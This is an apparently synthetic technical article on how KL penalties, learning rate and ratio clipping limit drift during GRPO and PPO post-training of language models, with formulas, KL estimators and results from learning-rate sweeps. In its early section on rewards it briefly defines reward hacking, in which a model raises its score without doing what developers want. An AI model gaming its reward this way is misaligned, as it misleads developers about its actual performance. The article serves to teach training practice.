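# KL Penalties, Learning Rate and Clipping as Limits on Drift in Reinforcement Learning Post-Training

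## What drifts in reinforcement learning post-training, and how to measure it

Reinforcement learning post-training comes after pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use this stage to make models follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write working code.

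Each adjustment moves the model further from its starting point. Training is meant to change the model, but some of the change can be harmful. The model may learn tricks that raise its score without improving its answers, settle into one narrow way of responding, or get worse at tasks outside the training set. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "over-optimization" for cases where a model learns too much from one reward and its performance elsewhere drops.

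Three settings can limit how far the model moves. A KL penalty penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model, usually a copy of the starting model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions). A small learning rate makes every update smaller. Clipping removes the learning signal for a token whose probability has already shifted far enough. These settings are not interchangeable. Clipping compares the model with the version that wrote the current batch of responses, which changes with every batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which normally stays fixed. The learning rate scales the updates without comparing the model with either one.

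### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and used it to further train a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on mathematics. The training used about 144,000 questions, and for each one the model wrote 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens. The snapshot of the model that writes the responses is called the sampling policy.

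A scoring procedure then gives each response a number, the reward. The two main kinds of procedure are reward models and verifiers. A reward model is a second neural network, which developers train to predict a judgment such as which of two answers a person would prefer. A verifier is a program that checks something definite, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the code passes its tests. DeepSeek used a reward model even for mathematics. Many later projects use verifiers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that verifier rewards are often sparse and binary but easy to obtain. Both kinds of reward are proxies for what the developers want, and a model can raise its reward without doing what they want, which is called reward hacking. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less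 prone to over-optimization than reward models, which is one reason the KL penalty has become less common.

Raw rewards are a poor training signal, since a reward of 1 means something different on a question the model always solves and on one it almost never solves. The next job is to turn rewards into advantages, which state how much better or worse a response did than expected. GRPO takes the expectation from the other responses to the same prompt:

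$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Suppose there are four, and a verifier gives one of them a 1 and the rest a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In the basic version, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, documentation from the research institute Ai2 for its open training library, describes a version of the trainer that drops such groups before the update to save computation. Ai2 also points out that rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 lead to the same advantages, because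 dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

Finally, the optimizer changes the weights so that tokens in responses with positive advantages become more probable and those in responses with negative advantages become less probable. The changed model then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

### The objective and its three controls

The quantity that GRPO maximizes is an average over tokens. Token $t$ of the $i$-th response contributes

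$$S_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat{D}_{i,t}$$

and the whole objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_i \tfrac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t S_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $o_i$ is the $i$-th response and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. The two sums average over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group, and the expectation averages over prompts and samples. Two of the three controls are inside $S_{i,t}$.

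Clipping acts on the probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, which is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. The two policies are the same at the start of an update, so the ratio starts at 1 and moves as the weights change. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipping interval is 0.8 to 1.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective rises with the token's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum in the formula makes the rule one-sided, so a token with a positive advantage whose ratio has dropped to 0.7 still receives a gradient that raises its probability. Lambert, in *Q&A 2* of the same course, describes the result as a piecewise gradient, equal to the ordinary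 one in the active region and zero past the edge on the penalized side. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but doesn't prevent it from moving, so how firmly it restrains the policy in practice is a separate question.

The KL penalty is the last term of $S_{i,t}$. In that term, $\hat{D}_{i,t}$ estimates from one token how far the policy has diverged from the reference model, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. DeepSeek used $\beta = 0.04$. With $\beta = 0$, the term vanishes and the reference model is not used in training.

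The learning rate is missing from the formula because it belongs to the step that follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ gives a direction for changing the weights, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step in that direction. (Common optimizers also rescale the gradient.) DeepSeek set $\eta$ to one millionth. The learning rate limits how far the weights move at each step, whereas the KL penalty and clipping work on probabilities. Even if the objective favors a large change in the policy, a small $\eta$ spreads that change over many small steps.

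PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older of the two standard algorithms, has the same clipped term. It gets its advantages differently, from a value model, a further network that learns to predict the reward to expect from each point in a response. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves the memory and computation by doing without it. The KL penalty also enters elsewhere. In PPO as developers usually apply it to language models, the penalty comes off the reward at each token:

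$$r_t = r_\varphi - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $r_\varphi$ the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The reward model usually scores only the final token, so most tokens carry the penalty alone. In GRPO the penalty goes straight into the objective and leaves the advantages untouched.

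### Drift within a batch and drift since the start

The formula contains two ratios that are easy to confuse. The ratio used for clipping has the sampling policy in its denominator, while the one used for the penalty has the reference model there. Yao and colleagues give them separate Greek letters, which is worth copying. Even good documentation confuses them. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used open training tool, says that clipping "ensures that updates do not deviate excessively from the reference policy", but the ratio in the formula beside that sentence has the sampling policy in its denominator.

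The confusion matters because the two ratios measure different kinds of drift. Per-update drift is how far the policy has moved from the sampling policy while learning from one batch. Total drift is how far its outputs have moved from those of the starting model since training began. Suppose a token has a probability of 5 percent in some context, and each batch raises it by a tenth of its current value. The per-update ratio never exceeds 1.1, so clipping to an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 never affects the token. Yet after 20 batches its probability is about 34 percent, nearly seven times its starting value.

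*iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of GRPO that feeds the model its own best draft. The first line of its pseudocode copies the starting model into both the policy and the reference model. The sampling policy gets a new copy of the weights at the start of every iteration. The learning rate appears only at the end of the loop, where the weights change.

Some projects replace the reference model during training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces it with the current policy at the start of each outer round. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes periodic updates of the reference to the latest policy, meant to balance exploration against stability. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero without moving the policy back toward the original model, so the KL figure in the training log covers only the drift since the last reset.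 Measuring total drift in such a run requires keeping a copy of the original model and scoring responses against that as well.

### KL divergence in both directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the log ratio of the probabilities under $P$ and $Q$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Lambert explains it as the average extra length of messages that come from $P$ but use a code built for $Q$. He also corrects his own habit of calling it a distance, since it changes when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped and does not obey the triangle inequality.

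That asymmetry gives two measures of drift. Reverse KL, the form used in the usual penalty, puts the policy first and averages over responses sampled from the policy. Forward KL puts the starting or reference model first and averages over responses sampled from that model.

While drift is slight the two are close, but they part when the policy abandons something. Imagine that the reference model answers a prompt in style A half of the time and in style B the other half, and that after training the policy uses style B only 1 percent of the time. Reverse KL is 0.64 nats and forward KL 1.61. Push the share of B down to one in ten thousand, and reverse KL creeps up to 0.69, close to its ceiling in this example, the natural logarithm of 2. Forward KL goes to 3.9 and has no ceiling. Reverse KL barely registers the last stages of the loss because the policy almost never visits the place where the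 loss occurred. A moderate reverse KL is therefore compatible with the near-complete disappearance of half of what the model used to do. (Forward KL is also the form that Shenfeld and colleagues, as Lambert reports, found to track forgetting.)

### Estimating KL from samples

Training programs can compute the divergence between two language models exactly at one position in a response by summing over the vocabulary. An exact calculation over whole responses is infeasible because the sum has a term for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are $10^{5000}$ terms. Training programs instead estimate the divergence from responses they have already sampled, using the difference between each token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model.

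The standard guide to doing this is a short blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Write $r$ for the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The simplest estimate, which Schulman calls k1, is the log ratio itself, $-\log r$. The estimate in the GRPO objective above is his k3:

$$k_3 = (r-1)-\log r$$

For example, in a two-token vocabulary, the policy might give each token a probability of 0.5 while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. Reverse KL is then $0.5\log(0.5/0.25)+0.5\log(0.5/0.75)$, or 0.144 nats, and forward KL is 0.131 nats.

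| Sampled token | Policy | Reference model | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.095 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Both estimates are correct on average, but they differ considerably on single tokens. k1 is negative whenever the reference model assigns the token a higher probability than the policy does, although true KL divergence is never negative. A small negative KL logged from a handful of samples is therefore sampling noise.

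The extra term in k3, $r-1$, fixes this without changing the average. The ratio $r$ averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples, because multiplying each ratio by the policy's probability gives the reference model's probability, and those probabilities sum to 1. The extra term therefore averages zero. k3 is never negative, because $\log r$ never exceeds $r-1$.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. With the means 0.1 apart, the true KL was 0.005, and the standard deviation was 20 times that value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. Estimating the KL to within 10% would therefore take about 40,000 independent samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. With the means 1 apart, the true KL was 0.5, and the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. Schulman's k2, half the squared log ratio, had about the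 same standard deviation as k3 but overestimated the larger KL by 25%.

Adding up the KL of successive updates, or of successive stretches between reference resets, does not give total drift. With the same figures, ten moves of 0.1 in one direction add up to a move of 1. Each move has a KL of 0.005 nats from its own starting point, which sums to 0.05, but the KL from start to finish is 0.5. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the displacement, so steady movement in one direction produces a total KL far larger than the sum of the per-update values. Movement back and forth can cancel out and leave no total drift.

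Schulman concluded that k3 looks strictly better than k2, and in both of his cases it also varied less than k1. The advantage over k1 does not hold for every kind of drift. One exception is the earlier example, in which the policy uses style B 1 percent of the time and the reference model uses it half of the time. If each style is a single token, the true reverse KL is 0.64, but k3 gives 0.19 on style A and 45 on style B. About 70 percent of the average k3 therefore comes from one sample in a hundred, and a batch with no B in it gives an estimate less than a third of the true KL. The spread of k1 is about a tenth that of k3 here. Logging both takes almost no extra compute, because they use the same two log-probabilities, and a wide gap between them is a sign that rare tokens dominate. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* offers a more thorough remedy,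 a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average.

All of this assumes that the tokens were sampled from the policy whose divergence is being measured. According to PyTorch's manual page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. In the two-token case, applying the same formula to tokens drawn from the reference model gives an average k3 of 0.119, while the reverse KL is 0.144 and the forward KL is 0.131. The error is usually smaller in training, where the responses come from the sampling policy and a mismatch appears once the policy has taken its first step on the batch. The mismatch grows when a program takes many steps on the same responses or trains on old ones. Yao and colleagues stress that even an accurate KL estimate does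 not guarantee a correct gradient when it is used as a penalty.

### What a KL figure leaves out

The statement "the KL was 5" is too incomplete to use. Among other things, it leaves out the direction, though the KL in a training log is nearly always reverse KL because the samples come from the policy.

KL per response can be a thousand times larger than KL per token. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so an average of 0.01 nats per token is 1 nat over a 100-token answer and 10 nats over a 1,000-token chain of reasoning. Ai2 defines its main KL metric as a sum over the tokens of each response. Hugging Face describes its own as an average "calculated over generated completions", which doesn't specify whether it is per token or per response. Per-response KL rises when a model writes longer answers, even if its divergence at each token hasn't changed, so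 response length belongs on the same chart.

The logged drift figure covers only training prompts, since those are the ones with responses to score. If a policy has trained on mathematics, the logged figure doesn't show whether it has also drifted on small talk. Measuring drift on other prompts requires sampling new responses from the policy on a fixed set of those prompts, then running the responses through both the policy and the reference model. The measurements are comparable across checkpoints if the prompt set and sampling settings stay the same.

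Some runs have no KL figure. Hugging Face sets the KL coefficient to zero by default and logs KL only when the coefficient is not zero. A user who accepts the defaults still gets the share of tokens that hit the clip, which concerns per-update drift, but gets no record of total drift. A developer can measure total drift without changing training by keeping the starting model and periodically scoring a sample of responses against it.

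### A run with no penalty

Lambert shows the reward and KL logged during a public run of OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2. The run applied GRPO directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first, using rewards from a verifier and a KL coefficient of zero. The reward rose over about a million episodes. The KL to the reference model also rose, then fluctuated without returning to zero or growing uncontrollably. Lambert calls this a healthy pattern and notes that a very large KL usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

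Nothing in the objective pulled the policy back toward the reference model. KL was only measured, not penalized, yet it stopped climbing steadily. So removing the penalty does not by itself make a model drift without limit, at least with this model and this reward. Lambert's broader explanation is that training on a model's own samples already favors solutions close to where it started.

The curve gives limited evidence of what the policy was doing on the plateau. KL measures how far the policy is from the starting model but not in which direction, so the policy can keep changing while its KL stays level. If the log follows Ai2's definition, the metric is a sum over response tokens, so changes in answer length could account for some of the fluctuation. A chart of reward and KL on the training prompts also doesn't show how the model performed on anything else.

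## Setting the learning rate: how much drift a small step allows

The OLMo run had no KL penalty, but its optimizer could still move the weights only a little at each step. A low learning rate slows drift but doesn't limit the total, because many small steps can move the policy as far from its starting point as a few large ones. Judging whether a rate is safe therefore also requires knowing the number of steps and having some idea of whether they point the same way.

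### How far one Adam step moves a weight

Most developers train language models with the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. It then changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where the hats mark a correction for averages that started at zero and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient were ten times larger, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ would both grow tenfold and the step would stay the same. The learning rate $\eta$ is therefore close to being a unit of distance. A weight whose gradient never changes moves by $\eta$ per step. A weight with noisy gradients moves less, because positive and negative gradients cancel in $m$ but not in $v$.

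If the gradients are pure noise, theory predicts a typical (root-mean-square) step of $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$ times the learning rate, where $\beta_1$ is the share of $m$ that carries over from one step to the next. At the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this factor is 0.23. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, measured typical steps of 0.19 to 0.27 times the learning rate at six points during GRPO training of four models. These steps are roughly the size that noise alone would produce.

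Individual weights can move further. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) proves that, ignoring weight decay, one step cannot move a weight by more than $\eta\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_2)}$, where $\beta_2$ is the carry-over for $v$. This limit is $10\eta$ at PyTorch's default settings and $1.4\eta$ at the $\beta_2 = 0.95$ that the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen developers use. Only contrived gradients bring a step near the limit. With the default settings, 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a burst of large ones produced a peak step of $6.6\eta$.

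### From one step to a whole run

Zhao and colleagues trained two of their models for 272 steps at a learning rate of $1.41\times10^{-6}$. If a typical step is 0.2 times the rate and every step points the same way, each weight moves by

$$0.2 \times 1.41\times10^{-6} \times 272 \approx 7.7\times10^{-5}$$

If the steps are uncorrelated, they partly cancel and the distance grows only with the square root of their number:

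$$0.2 \times 1.41\times10^{-6} \times \sqrt{272} \approx 4.7\times10^{-6}$$

That lower figure is too low for Adam. Because $m$ keeps nine tenths of its value from one step to the next, consecutive steps are similar even when the gradients are uncorrelated. A typical weight with uncorrelated gradients therefore moves about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ in $T$ steps, or $2.3\times10^{-5}$ here.

The measured changes fit that estimate well. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained at $2\times10^{-6}$, the reported change works out at about $3.2\times10^{-5}$ per weight. The formula $\eta\sqrt{T}$ gives $3.3\times10^{-5}$, while perfectly aligned steps would have given about $1.1\times10^{-4}$. Most of the movement in weight space looks like a random walk. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of direction by comparing each new gradient with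 the accumulated average $m$. Their cosine similarity was −0.007 in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning.

That noise could still mask a weak but consistent tendency. If each gradient had a consistent part only 2 percent as large as its random part, the cosine similarity would be about 0.002, too small to notice. But the consistent part of the movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. The consistent part would be a third as large as the random part after 272 steps and equal to it after 2,500.

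In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the total change in each weight matrix into directions ranked by size. The largest component moved almost linearly through training. When they rescaled that component to the size of the full change and added it alone to the base model, the resulting model recovered on average 99 percent of the trained model's reasoning performance. The changes that improve reasoning may therefore accumulate steadily even while most of the weight movement cancels out.

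### The KL of a small step

For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence between the policy before and after is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities react to movement in each direction. No term is simply proportional to $\delta$, because the KL has its minimum at $\delta=0$ and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. Doubling the learning rate doubles $\delta$ and so quadruples the KL of that update.

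Suppose one update has a KL of $10^{-5}$ nats per token. If 272 such updates were uncorrelated, the total KL would be about 0.003 nats per token. If they all pointed in the same direction, $\delta$ would be 272 times as large and the KL about 74,000 times as large, or 0.74 nats per token, though the approximation is rough at that size. Real runs fall between these two cases. The policy is also far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a short, consistent movement can change its outputs more than a long, random one.

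This arithmetic gives a reason to prefer a small rate even when the run has to be longer to compensate. If the rate is halved and the number of steps doubled, the consistent movement covers the same distance, but the KL from random movement halves because it grows with $\eta^2T$. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for plain gradient steps, where expected progress is proportional to the rate and the harm from gradient noise is proportional to its square. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the trade-off in supervised fine-tuning, using small models trained first on English and then on Spanish. Lower rates caused less forgetting of English, but at the low end, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss on Spanish rose in inverse proportion to the rate, with no further benefit.

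Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, call the KL limit on a single on-policy update a "one-step KL leash". It limits how much drift each update can cause, but not the total drift.

### A learning-rate sweep under GRPO

Zhao and colleagues compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update evenly across the directions of a weight matrix. They trained two 1.2-billion-parameter models of their own, along with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two open models from Alibaba. Each run made two passes through 35,000 mathematics problems, with 256 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, each up to 3,072 tokens long. A verifier gave each response a reward of 0 or 1. The learning rate stayed constant, without warmup.

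For each model and optimizer, they tried a range of learning rates, spaced by factors of 2 for their own models and by factors of $\sqrt{2}$ near the best value for Qwen3. They chose the rate with the highest final accuracy on 4,500 held-out problems and repeated that run with three random seeds. The relative weight change below is the size of the total change divided by the size of the original weights, averaged over matrices.

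| Starting model | Best AdamW rate | Relative weight change | Best Muon rate | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, pretrained with AdamW | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.14% | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.23% |
| 1.2B, pretrained with Muon | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.11% | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.37% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | $1.41\times10^{-6}$ | 0.07% | $5.66\times10^{-6}$ | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-4B | $1.41\times10^{-6}$ | 0.09% | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.27% |

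A tiny change in the weights can accompany a large change in behavior. Training with AdamW changed the weights of Qwen3-1.7B by less than a thousandth, and the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 51 to 78 percent.

Drift was measured as forward KL from the initial policy on 1,000 held-out prompts. At the same learning rate, AdamW produced more drift than Muon on all four models, and Muon needed a higher rate to drift as far. Step length explains only part of this difference, since AdamW's typical step was 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as Muon's, while the two optimizers' best learning rates differed by a factor of 2 to 4. On Qwen3-1.7B, Muon's total weight change was nearly four times as large as AdamW's, but its largest change along any single direction was about 40 percent smaller. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor substitute for measuring KL. Forgetting followed forward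 KL more closely than it followed the learning rate or the weight change.

The sweep does not isolate the learning rate, because every run also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. That coefficient is a fortieth of the one in *DeepSeekMath*, but a penalty pulls harder as the policy moves away from the reference model. The penalty would have acted most strongly in the runs with the highest learning rates, so the sweep may understate how far those rates alone would have moved the policy.

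### High rates with no KL penalty

Few published ablations vary the learning rate with the penalty switched off. The most detailed is *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simple web pages by clicking and typing. Supervised fine-tuning had already brought the model to a success rate of 49.1 percent on 11 tasks. After GRPO with no penalty, it scored 52.7 percent at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, 49.1 at $5\times10^{-6}$, 33.3 at $1\times10^{-5}$ and zero at $2\times10^{-5}$. With only 55 test episodes, the small gain at the lowest rate is within the noise, but the losses at the two highest rates are not. The damaged models failed by producing invalid output, not by exploiting the reward.

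A KL coefficient of 0.05 prevented the collapse at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The model again scored 49.1 percent, with the same outcome as the supervised model in every episode, so the penalty had also prevented any visible improvement. Warming the rate up and then decaying it avoided the collapse too, but produced no credible gain. The low rate did improve results on ten other tasks, by 12 to 18 percentage points. These tasks were chosen because the model already did better on them when sampling than when always picking its most likely action.

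Gan and colleagues also looked for the weights responsible for the damage at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$. The embedding weights, which convert tokens into vectors, had moved the most, but restoring them to their original values only raised success on a harder subset of tasks from 11 to about 14 percent. Restoring the attention weights alone raised it to 37 percent, and restoring the feed-forward weights alone raised it to 40 percent, about where it had been before GRPO.

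Miahi and Belilovsky also swept learning rates without a KL penalty, using GRPO on mathematics problems, and found that rates above about $5\times10^{-6}$ destabilized training. Their main runs, at $3\times10^{-6}$, improved for 400 steps and leveled off on all five models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

How high the learning rate can go depends on the setup. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) reports GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B that lasted about 1,000 updates at rates up to $1\times10^{-5}$. A rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ gave the best accuracy on MATH-500, while $1\times10^{-5}$ gave the best average score on AIME24, a set of competition problems.

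For GRPO on all of a model's weights with AdamW, these results support starting between $1\times10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$, testing nearby values spaced by factors of 2, and being cautious above $5\times10^{-6}$. These numbers do not apply to other optimizers. Muon's best rates were higher, and plain stochastic gradient descent needs a rate much higher than Muon's because it does not rescale gradients.

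### Long runs at a low rate

A learning rate that works for a few hundred steps can fail later. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base at $1\times10^{-6}$ with no KL penalty and only one update per batch. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed near step 300. Such runs usually use a fast program to generate responses and another to compute gradients, and rounding differences make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. This gap grew at about the same time as accuracy collapsed. When they cut the rate to $1\times10^{-7}$, the gap stayed small for more than 1,500 steps. They conclude that the gap depends on how training moves the weights as well as on numerical precision.

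No single threshold for learning rate times steps separates runs that collapse from runs that don't. The collapse in Zhang and colleagues' study came at a product of $3\times10^{-4}$, but Miahi and Belilovsky's runs reached four times that, $1.2\times10^{-3}$, without collapsing. Response length may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per response, while Miahi and Belilovsky allowed 2,048, and Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of response length.

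They also use response length as a warning sign, because in their runs the average response roughly tripled within a few steps, well before the collapse. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The interval that worked best was about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump in length. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, while halving every 250 only delayed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family, so it is a starting guess for other training runs.

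Decaying the learning rate slows drift further, but only a schedule that ends near zero limits the total. Under a cosine decay to zero, the rates add up to half the peak rate times the number of steps. With a floor at a tenth of the starting rate, the weights can keep moving indefinitely at a tenth of their original speed. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, so weak, mostly random gradients produce steps about as long as informative ones. This is another reason to stop the run or decay the rate once the reward has flattened. For very long runs, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adds a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference policy.

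### Why so few weights appear to change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning, across seven algorithms, and found that only 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stricter test of equality and found that 36 to 92 percent of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with less than 19 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

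Most weights appear unchanged after a reinforcement learning update, in large part because of rounding. Developers commonly run these models in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values near a weight $w$ are about $|w|/128$ apart, so a change smaller than roughly $|w|/256$ usually rounds away. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights had nonzero gradients at each step, yet about 99 percent of the rounded weights did not change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same contrast for a 30-billion-parameter model. In the full-precision copy that the optimizer updates, only 0.54 percent of the weights stayed the same after an update, compared with more than 99 percent in BF16.

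The median weight in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined is between 0.01 and 0.02. For a weight of 0.01, the rounding threshold is about $4\times10^{-5}$. By the earlier estimate, 272 steps at $1.41\times10^{-6}$ move a typical weight by about $2.3\times10^{-5}$, so even after a whole run, most weights of that size would have the rounded value they started with. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. They think precision is only part of the explanation, because runs on different data with different algorithms tended to change the same weights in a given model.

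Rounding makes very low learning rates less effective than they look. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) examines systems in which the optimizer keeps precise weights but the program generating responses gets a rounded copy. At a rate of $1\times10^{-6}$, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of that copy's weights changed per step on Qwen3-1.7B. If the rate decays far enough, the copy can stop changing while the optimizer's weights keep changing. The paper describes the copy as effectively frozen for the first 20 steps or so of training on logic puzzles. Held-out accuracy still rose from 12 to 22 percent in that time, so the few weights that did change were enough to matter, and a small number of changed weights does not mean that drift is small.

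### Batch size and updates per batch

Two runs with the same learning rate and data can have quite different room to drift if they divide the data into different numbers of optimizer updates. The movement estimate uses the number of updates, not the number of response batches. Zhao and colleagues' runs took 272 steps, from two passes through 35,000 problems at 256 per update. Splitting each batch into four parts, with an update after each, would give 1,088 updates from the same responses. At $1.41\times10^{-6}$, the distance for perfectly aligned steps would rise from $7.7\times10^{-5}$ to $3.1\times10^{-4}$ per weight, and the random-walk estimate would double to $4.7\times10^{-5}$.

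When noise dominates the gradient, raising Adam's learning rate with the square root of the batch size keeps the policy moving about as far on the same data. With four times as many responses per update, the noise halves. Adam's steps stay about the same length, so the part of each step that points in a consistent direction doubles. The same data provides only a quarter as many updates, however, so the policy moves half as far in that direction. Its random movement also halves. Doubling the learning rate restores both.

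Enlarging the batch while keeping the number of updates fixed moves the policy further in the consistent direction. Gan and colleagues found that sampling 16 or 32 responses per prompt made their model fail sooner at a high learning rate, and they describe a larger group of responses as a larger effective step.

Repeated updates on the same responses cause a further problem, because the policy that generated them becomes increasingly outdated. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a distributed setup in which four trainers each took several updates before sharing their results, while the responses kept coming from the last shared version. The Qwen models remained stable with eight updates per round, but Llama-3.2-3B became unstable with more than four, even at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$. A low rate keeps each update small, but the policy still moves further from the one that generated the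 responses with every update, and ratio clipping acts on that gap.

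## Setting the clip range: what it limits within one update

Clipping only removes some tokens from the gradient, and their probabilities can still change through updates from other tokens. The usual setting, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, therefore does not guarantee that every token's probability will stay within 20% of its starting value until the next batch.

### The clipped objective case by case

Write $\mu$ for a token's probability under the sampling policy and $\pi$ for its probability under the current policy, so that the ratio is $\rho = \pi/\mu$. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, rewrite the clipped term for one token as

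$$L=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)A & \text{if } \rho\le 1-\varepsilon \text{ and } A<0\\ (1+\varepsilon)A & \text{if } \rho\ge 1+\varepsilon \text{ and } A>0\\ \rho A & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first two lines are constants, so their gradient is zero. The third has the gradient $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this gives six cases:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
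|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes the probability up | Pushes it up | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Pushes it down | Pushes it down |

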